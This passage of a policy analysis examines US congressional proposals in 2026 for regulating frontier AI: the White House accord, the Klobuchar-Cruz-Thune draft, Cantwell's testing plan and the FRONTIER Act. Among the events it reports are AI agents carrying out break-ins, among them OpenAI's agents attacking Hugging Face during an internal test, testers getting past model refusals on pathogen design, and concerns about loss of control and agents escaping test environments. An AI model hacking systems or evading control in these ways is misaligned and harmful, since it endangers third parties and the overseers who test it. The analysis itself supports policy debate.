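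Tillis's plan uses the companies' technical knowledge, which Congress largely lacks, and unlike Johnson's, it could lead to a law. Its weakness is that the companies would control both the content and the timing of the rules. They could write rules that match what they already do, or take years to write them, and Tillis set no deadline.

### The case for acting now

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked for "decisive congressional action immediately", in line with what leading figures in AI were saying about slowing down. Part of his argument was that Congress should take the people building AI systems at their word when they say they need to slow down. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't help legislators decide what to vote for.

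Jeffries was vaguer on that. He pointed to the work of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had written a bipartisan House bill with Jay Obernolte of California. The bill would make large developers publish their plans for managing risk, a weaker measure than slowing them down, and its limits on state law had made it unpopular with some Democrats. NPR also reported that Democrats appeared ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Waiting might get them a stronger law, but it is hard to reconcile with "immediately".

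On September 15, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief White House strategist, spoke separately at a Washington event called the Pro-Human Assembly. The event was meant to convince Congress to move faster, according to Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. Both men wanted AI restricted. They both believed that AI is dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington was too slow, according to Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. The next day, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*).

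They had reached this position for different reasons. Sanders, who was preparing a bill to pause AI development, had written the previous November that AI is not inherently bad and that the question is "WHO controls it & for what purpose?" Bannon talked mostly about work. In January he had said that AI was shutting people out of entry-level jobs in their twenties, when most people enter a profession, and he blamed this for some of Trump's lost support among young voters.

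Neither of these is mainly an argument about catastrophic risk. A senator could accept everything Bannon said about jobs and still see no reason to test whether models can help people make biological weapons. The alliance showed that opposition to the AI companies was broad, but it did not produce a bill that many members supported. Bannon had no vote in Congress, and most of the Republicans who did were more cautious than he was.

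Public opinion was closer to Sanders and Bannon than to Trump. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The poll is better evidence than what was available in June because it was taken after the break-ins and included direct questions about safety, but it doesn't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

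### Divisions inside both parties

In about early June, before any of the summer's disclosures, the Washington news outlet NOTUS made the most systematic attempt to count members' views. Anusha Mathur, an editor there, collected public statements on AI and AI-related bills from as many members of Congress as she could and sorted the members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed". She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels in response.

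Mathur reported finding enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress: 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents. (Those figures add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, or roughly 80 members in each case. Fewer than 15% of the classified members in each party took the opposite view from their party's majority.

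The parties differed, and the Republicans who replied mostly attributed this to a preference for less government. "The less government is involved in this, the better," wrote Tom McClintock of California. But none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation.

The survey is less useful on frontier models than it looks because it measured attitudes to AI in general. Mathur also called her method "inherently subjective". She counted Senator Mike Lee of Utah as likely positive because he wanted easier permits for AI infrastructure, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon as likely critical because of a remark about privacy. But a member can want more data centers and still want the government to test the models that run in them. The members who had said enough about AI to be classified may have had firmer views than those who had not.

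Mathur's first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group than the final one. After she wrote to the members, those Democrats' communications staff sent what she described as anxious messages, insisting that the members' views were more nuanced. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that AI's effects could lead to "a revolution on our hands", but when she contacted him he also praised the innovation AI was "unleashing", and she moved him to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as more positive.

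Some of those Democrats may have meant what they said. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed to another influence, the "tremendous amount of money" that AI interests were putting into the elections. Some Democrats, like many Republicans, also worried about China.

Among conservatives the quarrel was louder. In January Bannon called it "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, described four groups competing for Trump's attention:

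- Accelerationists, including the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, want AI built quickly with few restrictions.
- Populists such as Bannon want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing.
- Pro-family groups want to protect children, and think that religious and family organizations should have a say in AI policy.
- National security conservatives worry about China getting hold of American technology.

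Tim Estes, the founder of a company that makes a child-safe AI product, told Mitchell that the groups outside the accelerationist camp represent more than 80% of Trump's base. He cited no poll for the figure, and many voters presumably belong to several of these groups or to none. Bannon, however, thought the accelerationists were by far the strongest camp on paper because of their ties to the White House.

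These groups had already shown they could defeat a White House proposal. In December 2025, House Republicans failed to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill after others in the party warned of federal overreach, Semafor reported. Some of the same Republicans also wanted new federal law. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee senator, said Trump had asked her to introduce a bill creating a single set of national rules for AI. She compared AI companies with manufacturers and logistics firms, which are already regulated, and said large technology companies contacted her "every single day" to object to her plan.

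By September, a Republican senator who opposed Trump on this issue would not have been alone. Josh Hawley wanted mandatory testing, Tillis wanted consequences for breaking industry rules, and John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with a Democrat. But they did not agree with each other. Roll Call found that neither party had settled on a plan, or in some cases on whether Congress needed to act.

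### The China argument

Johnson's main objection to a slowdown was that "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. Many Republicans told NOTUS much the same. Andy Barr of Kentucky described AI as an economic issue, a security issue and "a China issue". The argument also has supporters on the center-left. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that the Chinese government regards the AI race as existential and that the United States does not take it as seriously.

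The concern that American developers could lose their lead in AI is a reason against legislation only if a law would slow them enough to cost them the lead, and losing the lead would be worse than whatever the law might prevent.

Whether a law would slow developers depends on what it requires. A moratorium, which Johnson was arguing against, would slow them by design. Sanders wanted something close to a moratorium, but the main bipartisan proposals did not call for that. Obernolte and Trahan would have developers publish safety frameworks, and Hawley and Blumenthal would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Writing a framework takes staff time but doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Testing could delay a release. CAISI, the federal center that tests models, has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, so companies could have to wait if Congress made testing compulsory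 without paying for more testers. Opponents rarely raise this practical objection.

Opponents usually make a broader claim. Vince Fong, a California Republican, told NOTUS that more regulation now "will stifle innovation". TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* quotes Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of the super PAC Leading the Future, as saying of state AI laws that "It's going to slow us in the race against China". Vlasto objected to companies having to follow many different laws. A single federal standard would solve that problem, so his objection is not an argument against federal regulation itself.

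American companies also faced delays without a law. The export-control order in June cut off all users' access to two leading models for a time, and OpenAI stopped training for weeks because of failures in its own security. The Democratic senators who wrote to the White House in August had warned that inconsistent federal decisions could push customers toward Chinese models. A statute that prevented one serious accident, or replaced sudden orders with rules that companies could plan for, might prevent more delay than it caused. That is as speculative as Fong's claim, but it shows that a law would not obviously slow companies down overall.

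In the remarks that NPR and Roll Call quoted, Johnson did not say how far ahead American companies were or how long a delay they could absorb. Without estimates of both, his argument counts equally against a month of testing and a permanent ban. The administration evidently thought companies could absorb a month's delay, at least if they chose it, since Trump's June order allows developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it.

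The American lead over China also depends on more than speed. Hawley has argued that the United States should limit China's ability to use American technology, especially semiconductors. The national security conservatives Mitchell described had clashed with the administration over Nvidia's chip sales to China. If computing power matters as much as they believe, Congress could protect the lead by restricting chip sales while still requiring American developers to test their models. An administration that opposes safety rules because the race is too close has to explain why it would still allow those sales.

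The last step compares the danger of a Chinese lead in AI with the danger of an American company losing control of a model. A Chinese lead could have grave military and economic consequences, and no American law binds a Chinese developer. But being ahead of China gives little protection if an American company loses control. American models carried out all of the summer's break-ins, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company.

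People who want binding rules have a good answer to the race between American companies, because a federal law would apply to all of them at once. Their answer to the race with China is less complete. According to Gold, leaders of the major AI companies had joined calls for worldwide cooperation on standards, but that would need China's consent, which Congress cannot legislate. Johnson's argument is therefore most convincing against a long American pause that China does not commit to match, and much less convincing against publishing safety plans or letting outsiders test models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, took a similar position in January, when he said the country needed transparency and accountability from the technology companies without so much regulation that it would lose to China.

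### What the administration did instead

The administration intervened in AI development during 2026, but mostly through decisions about one company at a time. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to be released publicly. In June the administration issued the export-control order on Mythos and Fable because officials were concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to initially limit its most advanced model to partners the government had approved.

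Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and not grounded in technical facts, and OpenAI said the approach was not sustainable. Gold reported that the disputes were eventually settled and that both companies released their models widely.

These cases support Trump's claim that the government already has considerable power over AI companies. They also show the drawback of using that power without a published standard, since neither company could have looked up in advance which capabilities would bring an order or how to get it lifted.

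Different parts of the government also wanted different things from Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove limits that stopped the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled against the designation, though a related case was still pending. After Hegseth's designation, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold models from foreigners because the models' safeguards might be too weak. The two decisions concerned different restrictions, so they are not strictly contradictory, but together they would have made it hard for a company to work out what the government wanted.

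The voluntary testing program also had problems. A few days after CAISI announced its May testing agreements, the White House had it delete the announcement, saying it would conflict with the coming executive order. According to Gold's sources, the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings. Some officials wanted the NSA to run the tests instead. Others thought only CAISI had suitable staff and the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has about three times as many people as CAISI, although American companies build most of the frontier models.

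Defenders of this approach told Gold that the government needed to stay flexible, because a regulatory system designed for today's models could soon be out of date. This is a serious objection to a statute that sets technical thresholds, but a weaker one to a statute that requires testing and lets an agency update the tests, as Congress does for many other technical subjects.

### The White House accord

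On September 15 Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI executives to the White House. They came on September 29, and Trump then published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text. Trump signed it, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the six companies.

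In the title, "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, not the superintelligence that Coxon and Hubinger had warned about. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era.

In the accord the companies accept that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the rest. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls:

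1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies are also to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes a separate assessment.
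4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations.

This commitment is specific. The clause about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents, and a board committee that hears from the auditors could make it harder for executives to ignore a warning. Two weeks earlier, advocacy groups had also asked the Senate for independent audits, but they wanted them to be mandatory.

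Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The accord contains no common standard to audit against, though the regular meetings might eventually produce one. The published passages also do not require a company to make its audit public or show it to the government, so outsiders could find it hard to tell whether the company had kept its word.

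A breach would have very few legal consequences. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino mentions no penalty, deadline or enforcement agency. Each company's board committee is supposed to make sure that problems are corrected. Beyond that, the main sanction would be embarrassment, or action by an angry president using his other powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that misled its customers about its safety controls, but such a case would be difficult because the commitments are so general.

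The signatories and the White House described the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu read this as a declaration that the job was done. Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vice President JD Vance spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

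Critics had reason to ask how hard the president had bargained. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donations are a reason for someone other than the White House to check compliance, though they don't make the commitments worthless.

Both sides in Congress could use the accord. A senator who agreed with Johnson could say that the companies were regulating themselves and should have time to show results. A senator closer to Tillis could say that the industry had written down what it was willing to do, and that a law making it compulsory would require little of the signatories beyond what they had already promised. The accord also weakened the claim that audits would give China the lead, because six of the most important American companies had just agreed to them.

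At the September 29 meeting, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

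## What the Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft would have required

The bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe. The senators had published no text in September, and none appears to have come out since. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft, Gold reported, but everyone else had to rely on short statements from senators and anonymous accounts from people close to the talks. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

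Most of the detail comes from two Reuters articles by Courtney Rozen from September 11 and 14. Her sources were Senate aides, lobbyists and a person familiar with the talks. Aides and lobbyists may describe a draft to suit their side, and the terms were not yet final. The reported provisions are best read as what the negotiators were considering in mid-September.

### The reported provisions

The bill would have applied to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. She named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with such models, but did not cite a source for this provision or specify a threshold.

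Two Senate aides told her that the bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. One aide said that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Doctors, drivers and manufacturers already have duties of care under ordinary negligence law. Such a duty usually sets a general standard instead of listing required steps, and a court or regulator decides later whether someone met it. Cruz's committee knew the idea from the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act. In July, parents who had lost children to online harms asked Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, to keep that duty in the bill, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

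The commerce secretary would have checked whether AI companies were meeting their duty, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist in Rozen (2026), *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The secretary could have asked a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and could also have sent government auditors to test its products. Independent tests matter because a company can document a safeguard thoroughly and still misjudge how well it works.

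The government would also have had the power to block the release of models it considered unsafe, according to one of the aides and the person familiar with the talks. A company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. The aides said the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which was a major dispute in itself.

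This would have been a change from the voluntary system. At the administration's request, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI did more safety tests. Lau and colleagues recount that a White House official then denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", since "no such permission is required or granted". Under the draft, as far as Rozen's sources described it, a company still would not have needed permission to release a model, but the government could have ordered it to wait.

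The draft might also have made government action more predictable for companies. In June, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic using export controls, which Senator Gillibrand and four colleagues called an "infrequently used authority" in their August letter. A statute written for unsafe models could state the grounds for blocking one and give the company a way to contest the order.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

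Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model, and testers find that it can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through designing a dangerous pathogen. The model usually refuses such requests, but the testers sometimes get past the refusals.

The government would first have to establish that the law applied to a model. Almost any definition would include the best model OpenAI has built. A small company's model, trained mainly on biological data and mediocre at everything else, would be harder to classify. It would fall below a threshold based on general ability. A threshold based on biological ability would include it, but someone would have to test the model before anyone knew whether the law applied. Rozen's sources did not say what the threshold would be or who would decide which models met it.

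If CAISI's testers make a dangerous finding under one of its voluntary agreements, the government already knows about it, but the commerce secretary may never hear of one made by a company's own testers. The reported draft would let the secretary ask for proof, but the secretary would need some reason to ask, and nobody described a duty to report a dangerous finding.

The next question is how many precautions the duty of care requires a reasonable company to take. The company could have removed dangerous material from the training data, trained the model to refuse more reliably, added a separate filter for questions about pathogens, or let only approved researchers use the model's biological abilities. Each measure would have reduced the risk, but none would have eliminated it.

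American judges have a well-known test for that question, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a biological attack would cause $100 billion in damage and an extra safeguard would cost $50 million. The company should add the safeguard if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 2,000. But nobody can measure the chance that precisely for a kind of attack that has never happened. Two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred, and the company's legal duty would depend on which of them the government or a judge believed.

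The company would probably also cite its competitors' practices. Courts treat common industry practice as evidence of what is reasonable, though not conclusive evidence. If the leading developers all released models with similar weaknesses, each could defend itself by citing the others. Congress could reduce this problem by listing required precautions in the bill or by telling an agency to write them. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and none of her sources mentioned a list of precautions.

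The negotiators had apparently not settled what a company would have to hand over if the secretary asked for proof, how quickly it would have to do so, or what would happen if it refused. The government would learn much less from a summary of the company's test results than from access to the model with its safeguards removed. It is also unclear whether the company could release the model while the secretary reviewed its response.

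The secretary could have trouble finding auditors to send. CAISI is small, and its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, leaving the head of its parent agency in temporary charge. Testing for biological danger requires people who know pathogens well, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified. CAISI could borrow such people from other agencies, as it already does for some tests, but the time this takes would matter to a company with a finished model.

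If the auditors confirmed the danger, someone would have to decide to block the release. Rozen's sources identified the decision-maker only as "the U.S. government". The commerce secretary would be the obvious choice, but it could also be the president or a panel of agencies.

A more basic gap is that the duty of care concerns what the company did, while the power to block concerns what the model can do. A company might take every reasonable precaution and still end up with a dangerous model. If the government could block a release only after proving that the company had broken its duty, that company could release the model. If the danger alone were enough, the government would need a rule for how much danger is too much, because any capable model can give a would-be attacker some help.

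The dispute then goes to federal court. The public descriptions fit two possible procedures. The government might issue an order that takes effect at once, leaving the company to ask a judge to lift it. The model would then stay off the market during the case unless the judge suspended the order. Or the government might have to ask the judge for an order first, in which case the company could release the model unless the judge granted a temporary ban.

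This difference is important for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the company can still switch such a model off later, as Anthropic quickly did in June. The difference is decisive when the company plans to publish the model's weights, the files that anyone needs to run it. People around the world will have copies within hours of publication, and no court can get them back. A bill that let the release go ahead during the case would therefore be almost useless against a dangerous downloadable model.

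The standard of proof was also unsettled. In an ordinary civil case, the side that sues must show that its claim is more likely true than not. A judge reviewing an agency's decision usually asks only whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had. That standard would be much easier for the government to meet if its evidence consisted of a few worrying tests. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), however, the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency. If Congress left "unsafe" undefined, judges would end up defining it. They would also need to hear some of the evidence in private, since a detailed account of what the model produced could help someone make the weapon.

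Nobody described how a block would end. The company might add a better filter and ask for another test. Unless the government had a deadline for running that test, an order meant to last until the problem was fixed could last indefinitely.

The same problem could come up after release, when a user finds a new way around the safeguards. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, a short summary of a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl, says that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. "Ongoing" presumably means that the department could seek one at any time, including after a model was on sale. It is understandable for a company to resist this, because customers will hesitate to build on a product that officials could remove next month. But if the power ended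 at release, it would not help with dangers discovered later, and people often find ways around safeguards only after many users have tried.

Newsquawk's account is second-hand and does not give Anthropic's reasons. It also reports a contrasting demand, that the bill require public disclosures about the risks of Anthropic's systems. In October the company faced similar criticism over a bill it had drafted itself. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the leaked text would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

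### Which dangers, and who does the testing

Before the August recess, lawmakers were still negotiating mandatory safety testing, government oversight and requirements to reduce risk, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*. These provisions make up most of the bill, and all of them were unresolved in mid-September.

The senators' public statements only partly show how they differ. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar described "government oversight of the greatest risks posed by AI models", including "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". A single bill could satisfy both, since Cruz was describing which dangers the law should cover and Klobuchar was mostly describing how it should work.

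The accounts of the draft seem to differ in the details, though. Klobuchar said developers would be required to work with government testers, while Rozen's sources described a weaker power that the commerce secretary could choose to use. A secretary who thought AI risk was exaggerated could leave it unused for years, and the president who appointed the secretary had called AI risk a hoax.

Cruz's list of dangers was also much shorter than the list in the public debate. It left out cyberattacks and loss of control, which had put Congress under pressure over the summer. The list appeared in a post on X rather than in legal text, and the aide who mentioned nuclear and biological weapons to Rozen gave them only as examples. But if the final text had followed Cruz's wording, the law would not have applied to the series of break-ins that Congress was responding to.

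The power to block a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. A duty to design models safely might have helped, if it applied to models still in development. Rozen's sources spoke of "products", which may or may not include a research model that no customer has used.

Congress could also define catastrophe by the size of the harm instead of its cause. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives released in June, includes in its definition a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals could meet that test, as could a pathogen. The summer's break-ins, which injured nobody, would not have met it by themselves, although a lawyer could argue that they showed a risk of something worse.

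Cantwell was the most open critic of the draft, though she was outside the negotiations. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that she had posted her concerns on X and that the disagreement was over how far the legislation should go. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it more specifically as a fight over who runs the safety tests.

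Cantwell wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models by scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design and maintain nuclear weapons. In her post she said the tests should find out whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. She had made the same case at a hearing on July 30 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A*, 2026), where she argued that the laboratories and federal experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security must take the lead (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*).

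Her choice of testers makes sense for the model in the example. Laboratory scientists with security clearances can compare its answers with what works, which a company's own staff may be unable to do, and they can do it without spreading the information. The laboratories' advantage is less obvious in testing for loss of control, where the AI companies and a few independent groups have much of the experience. The laboratories also have other work, so if every new frontier model had to wait for them, Congress would need to pay for enough testers to keep the wait short.

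In February, Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, were backing a bill under which a center at NIST would develop voluntary guidelines. The bill also included testing programs with the national laboratories, where companies could evaluate their systems, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Young (2026). By September, Cantwell wanted Congress to make the tests mandatory.

On October 7, Cantwell published a fuller plan. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described it as a set of principles for Congress, and she had not yet turned it into a bill. NIST would write measurable safety standards and update them as AI changed. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. These would cover cyberattacks, loss of human control, agents escaping from test environments,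 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Open-source models would have specialized standards. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, noted that states, companies and the White House were pursuing separate efforts.

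Cantwell's plan would make the company with the dangerous model wait for an auditor's approval, while the Senate draft would let it go ahead unless the government noticed the problem and acted in time. That seems to me the largest difference between them. Cantwell's approach is better at catching a danger that nobody in government suspects, but it also delays harmless models, and it cannot work until NIST has written standards precise enough to audit. That may be feasible for biological weapons, but researchers do not agree on what a passing result would look like for loss of control.

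### What the September 16 coalition wanted

The draft can also be compared with the letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on September 16, whose signers called their demands the minimum they would expect from a federal law. Twenty organizations and five individuals signed it, including Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

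The coalition's main demand was that the government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. The draft met this demand only in part. Its duty of care would have been binding, unlike the promises that six companies later made at the White House, but each company would have decided for itself what was reasonable until the commerce secretary or a court disagreed. The coalition wanted the government to write the rules in advance. Some developers might have preferred that too, because they could plan for rules they already knew.

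The signers also asked for audits that were mandatory, independent and transparent. Government auditors would have been independent of the companies and could have tested the models directly. But the secretary would have decided whether to send them, and nobody told Rozen that the results would be public. The signers complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do. Results kept inside the Commerce Department would have helped officials but done little for anyone else, so Anthropic's request for public disclosures would have brought the draft closer to what the letter asked for.

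Another gap is that the reported blocking power applied only to releases. The signers wanted models examined before deployment "both internally and externally", which would include models that a company uses only in its own offices. Under the draft, a developer could have let its own staff and agents use a dangerous model without the government being able to stop it.

The draft conflicted with the letter on state law, because the signers wanted a federal floor and the negotiators wanted to stop states from enforcing some of their own rules. The signers had asked for enforceable standards without specifying how the government should enforce them. The draft included one strong enforcement measure, the power to block a release. A senator who cared most about stopping a dangerous model could reasonably have preferred the draft to a law with better standards but no power to block a release.

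### The case for a narrower duty

Thune argued that with a limited bill, Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting the United States in the AI race. His argument was partly about compliance costs. A duty that covers only mass harm requires nothing new of most developers, and even the largest companies can concentrate their lawyers and testers on a few dangers.

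Thune wanted to avoid a broader duty like the one in the Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), that act would have made developers and companies that deploy AI liable for failing to prevent foreseeable harm in general. People use general-purpose models for medical questions, tax returns and relationship advice, and some of the answers will foreseeably be wrong. A developer cannot test for every such mistake before release, but it can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the list of dangerous tasks is much shorter and experts largely agree on it.

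A power limited to biological and nuclear weapons would also be much harder to turn against a company for political reasons, especially if the government had to convince a judge. Officials who can block any "unsafe" model may be tempted to use that word for models they dislike. Lau and colleagues reported that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement warning that a company could break consumer protection law by designing its chatbot to serve "ideological objectives". Hegseth's action against Anthropic had also followed a dispute with the company.

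A narrow bill could also attract people who distrust regulation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Cantwell's plan, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, provided it replaced the patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". His company had an obvious interest in rules it could accept, but his advice has some merit. Congress can amend a law on weapons later, and an agency that has spent a year enforcing it will know more about what a wider law should require.

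These arguments support a short list of dangers much better than they support an optional test. Congress could require every frontier model to be tested for biological and nuclear risks only. That would cover fewer dangers than Cantwell's plan but be just as strict about them. It would also have caught the model in the example without relying on the commerce secretary to ask the right question. The case for leaving out cyberattacks is even weaker, because AI agents had already proved able to carry them out and the June executive order required agencies to build a test for that ability.

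## The rival bills and how each would work

While Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune kept their draft private, other members of Congress made competing proposals. Some would make companies disclose their safety plans, others would have the government test models or switch them off, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. The most detailed proposal, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, settles many of the questions that the Senate negotiators had left open.

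### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan announced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They introduced it two days later with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, their discussion draft from June. They revised the draft over seven weeks in response to outside comments, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and its Science, Space, and Technology committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

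The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts from computing power. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, a number of calculations written as a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The duties then grow with the developer's size, which the bill measures over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model no later than its release, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
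- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also register with the department, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it. An outside auditor checks every year whether it has done so.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

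The June draft had defined large developers by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million. Adding a spending test makes sense because a company can spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model before it earns much revenue.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and loss of control, which Cruz had left off his public list. The bill defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

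The attack on Hugging Face did not cause harm on that scale, but the bill's reporting rule would probably still have applied, because loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. For OpenAI that would have been soon after the security alert of July 19 at the latest, and arguably in late May, when one of its teams first noticed the agents' messages. OpenAI could have disputed the earlier date, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

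But reporting would not have kept the agents contained. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, pushed to add language on containing models and to hold a markup in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

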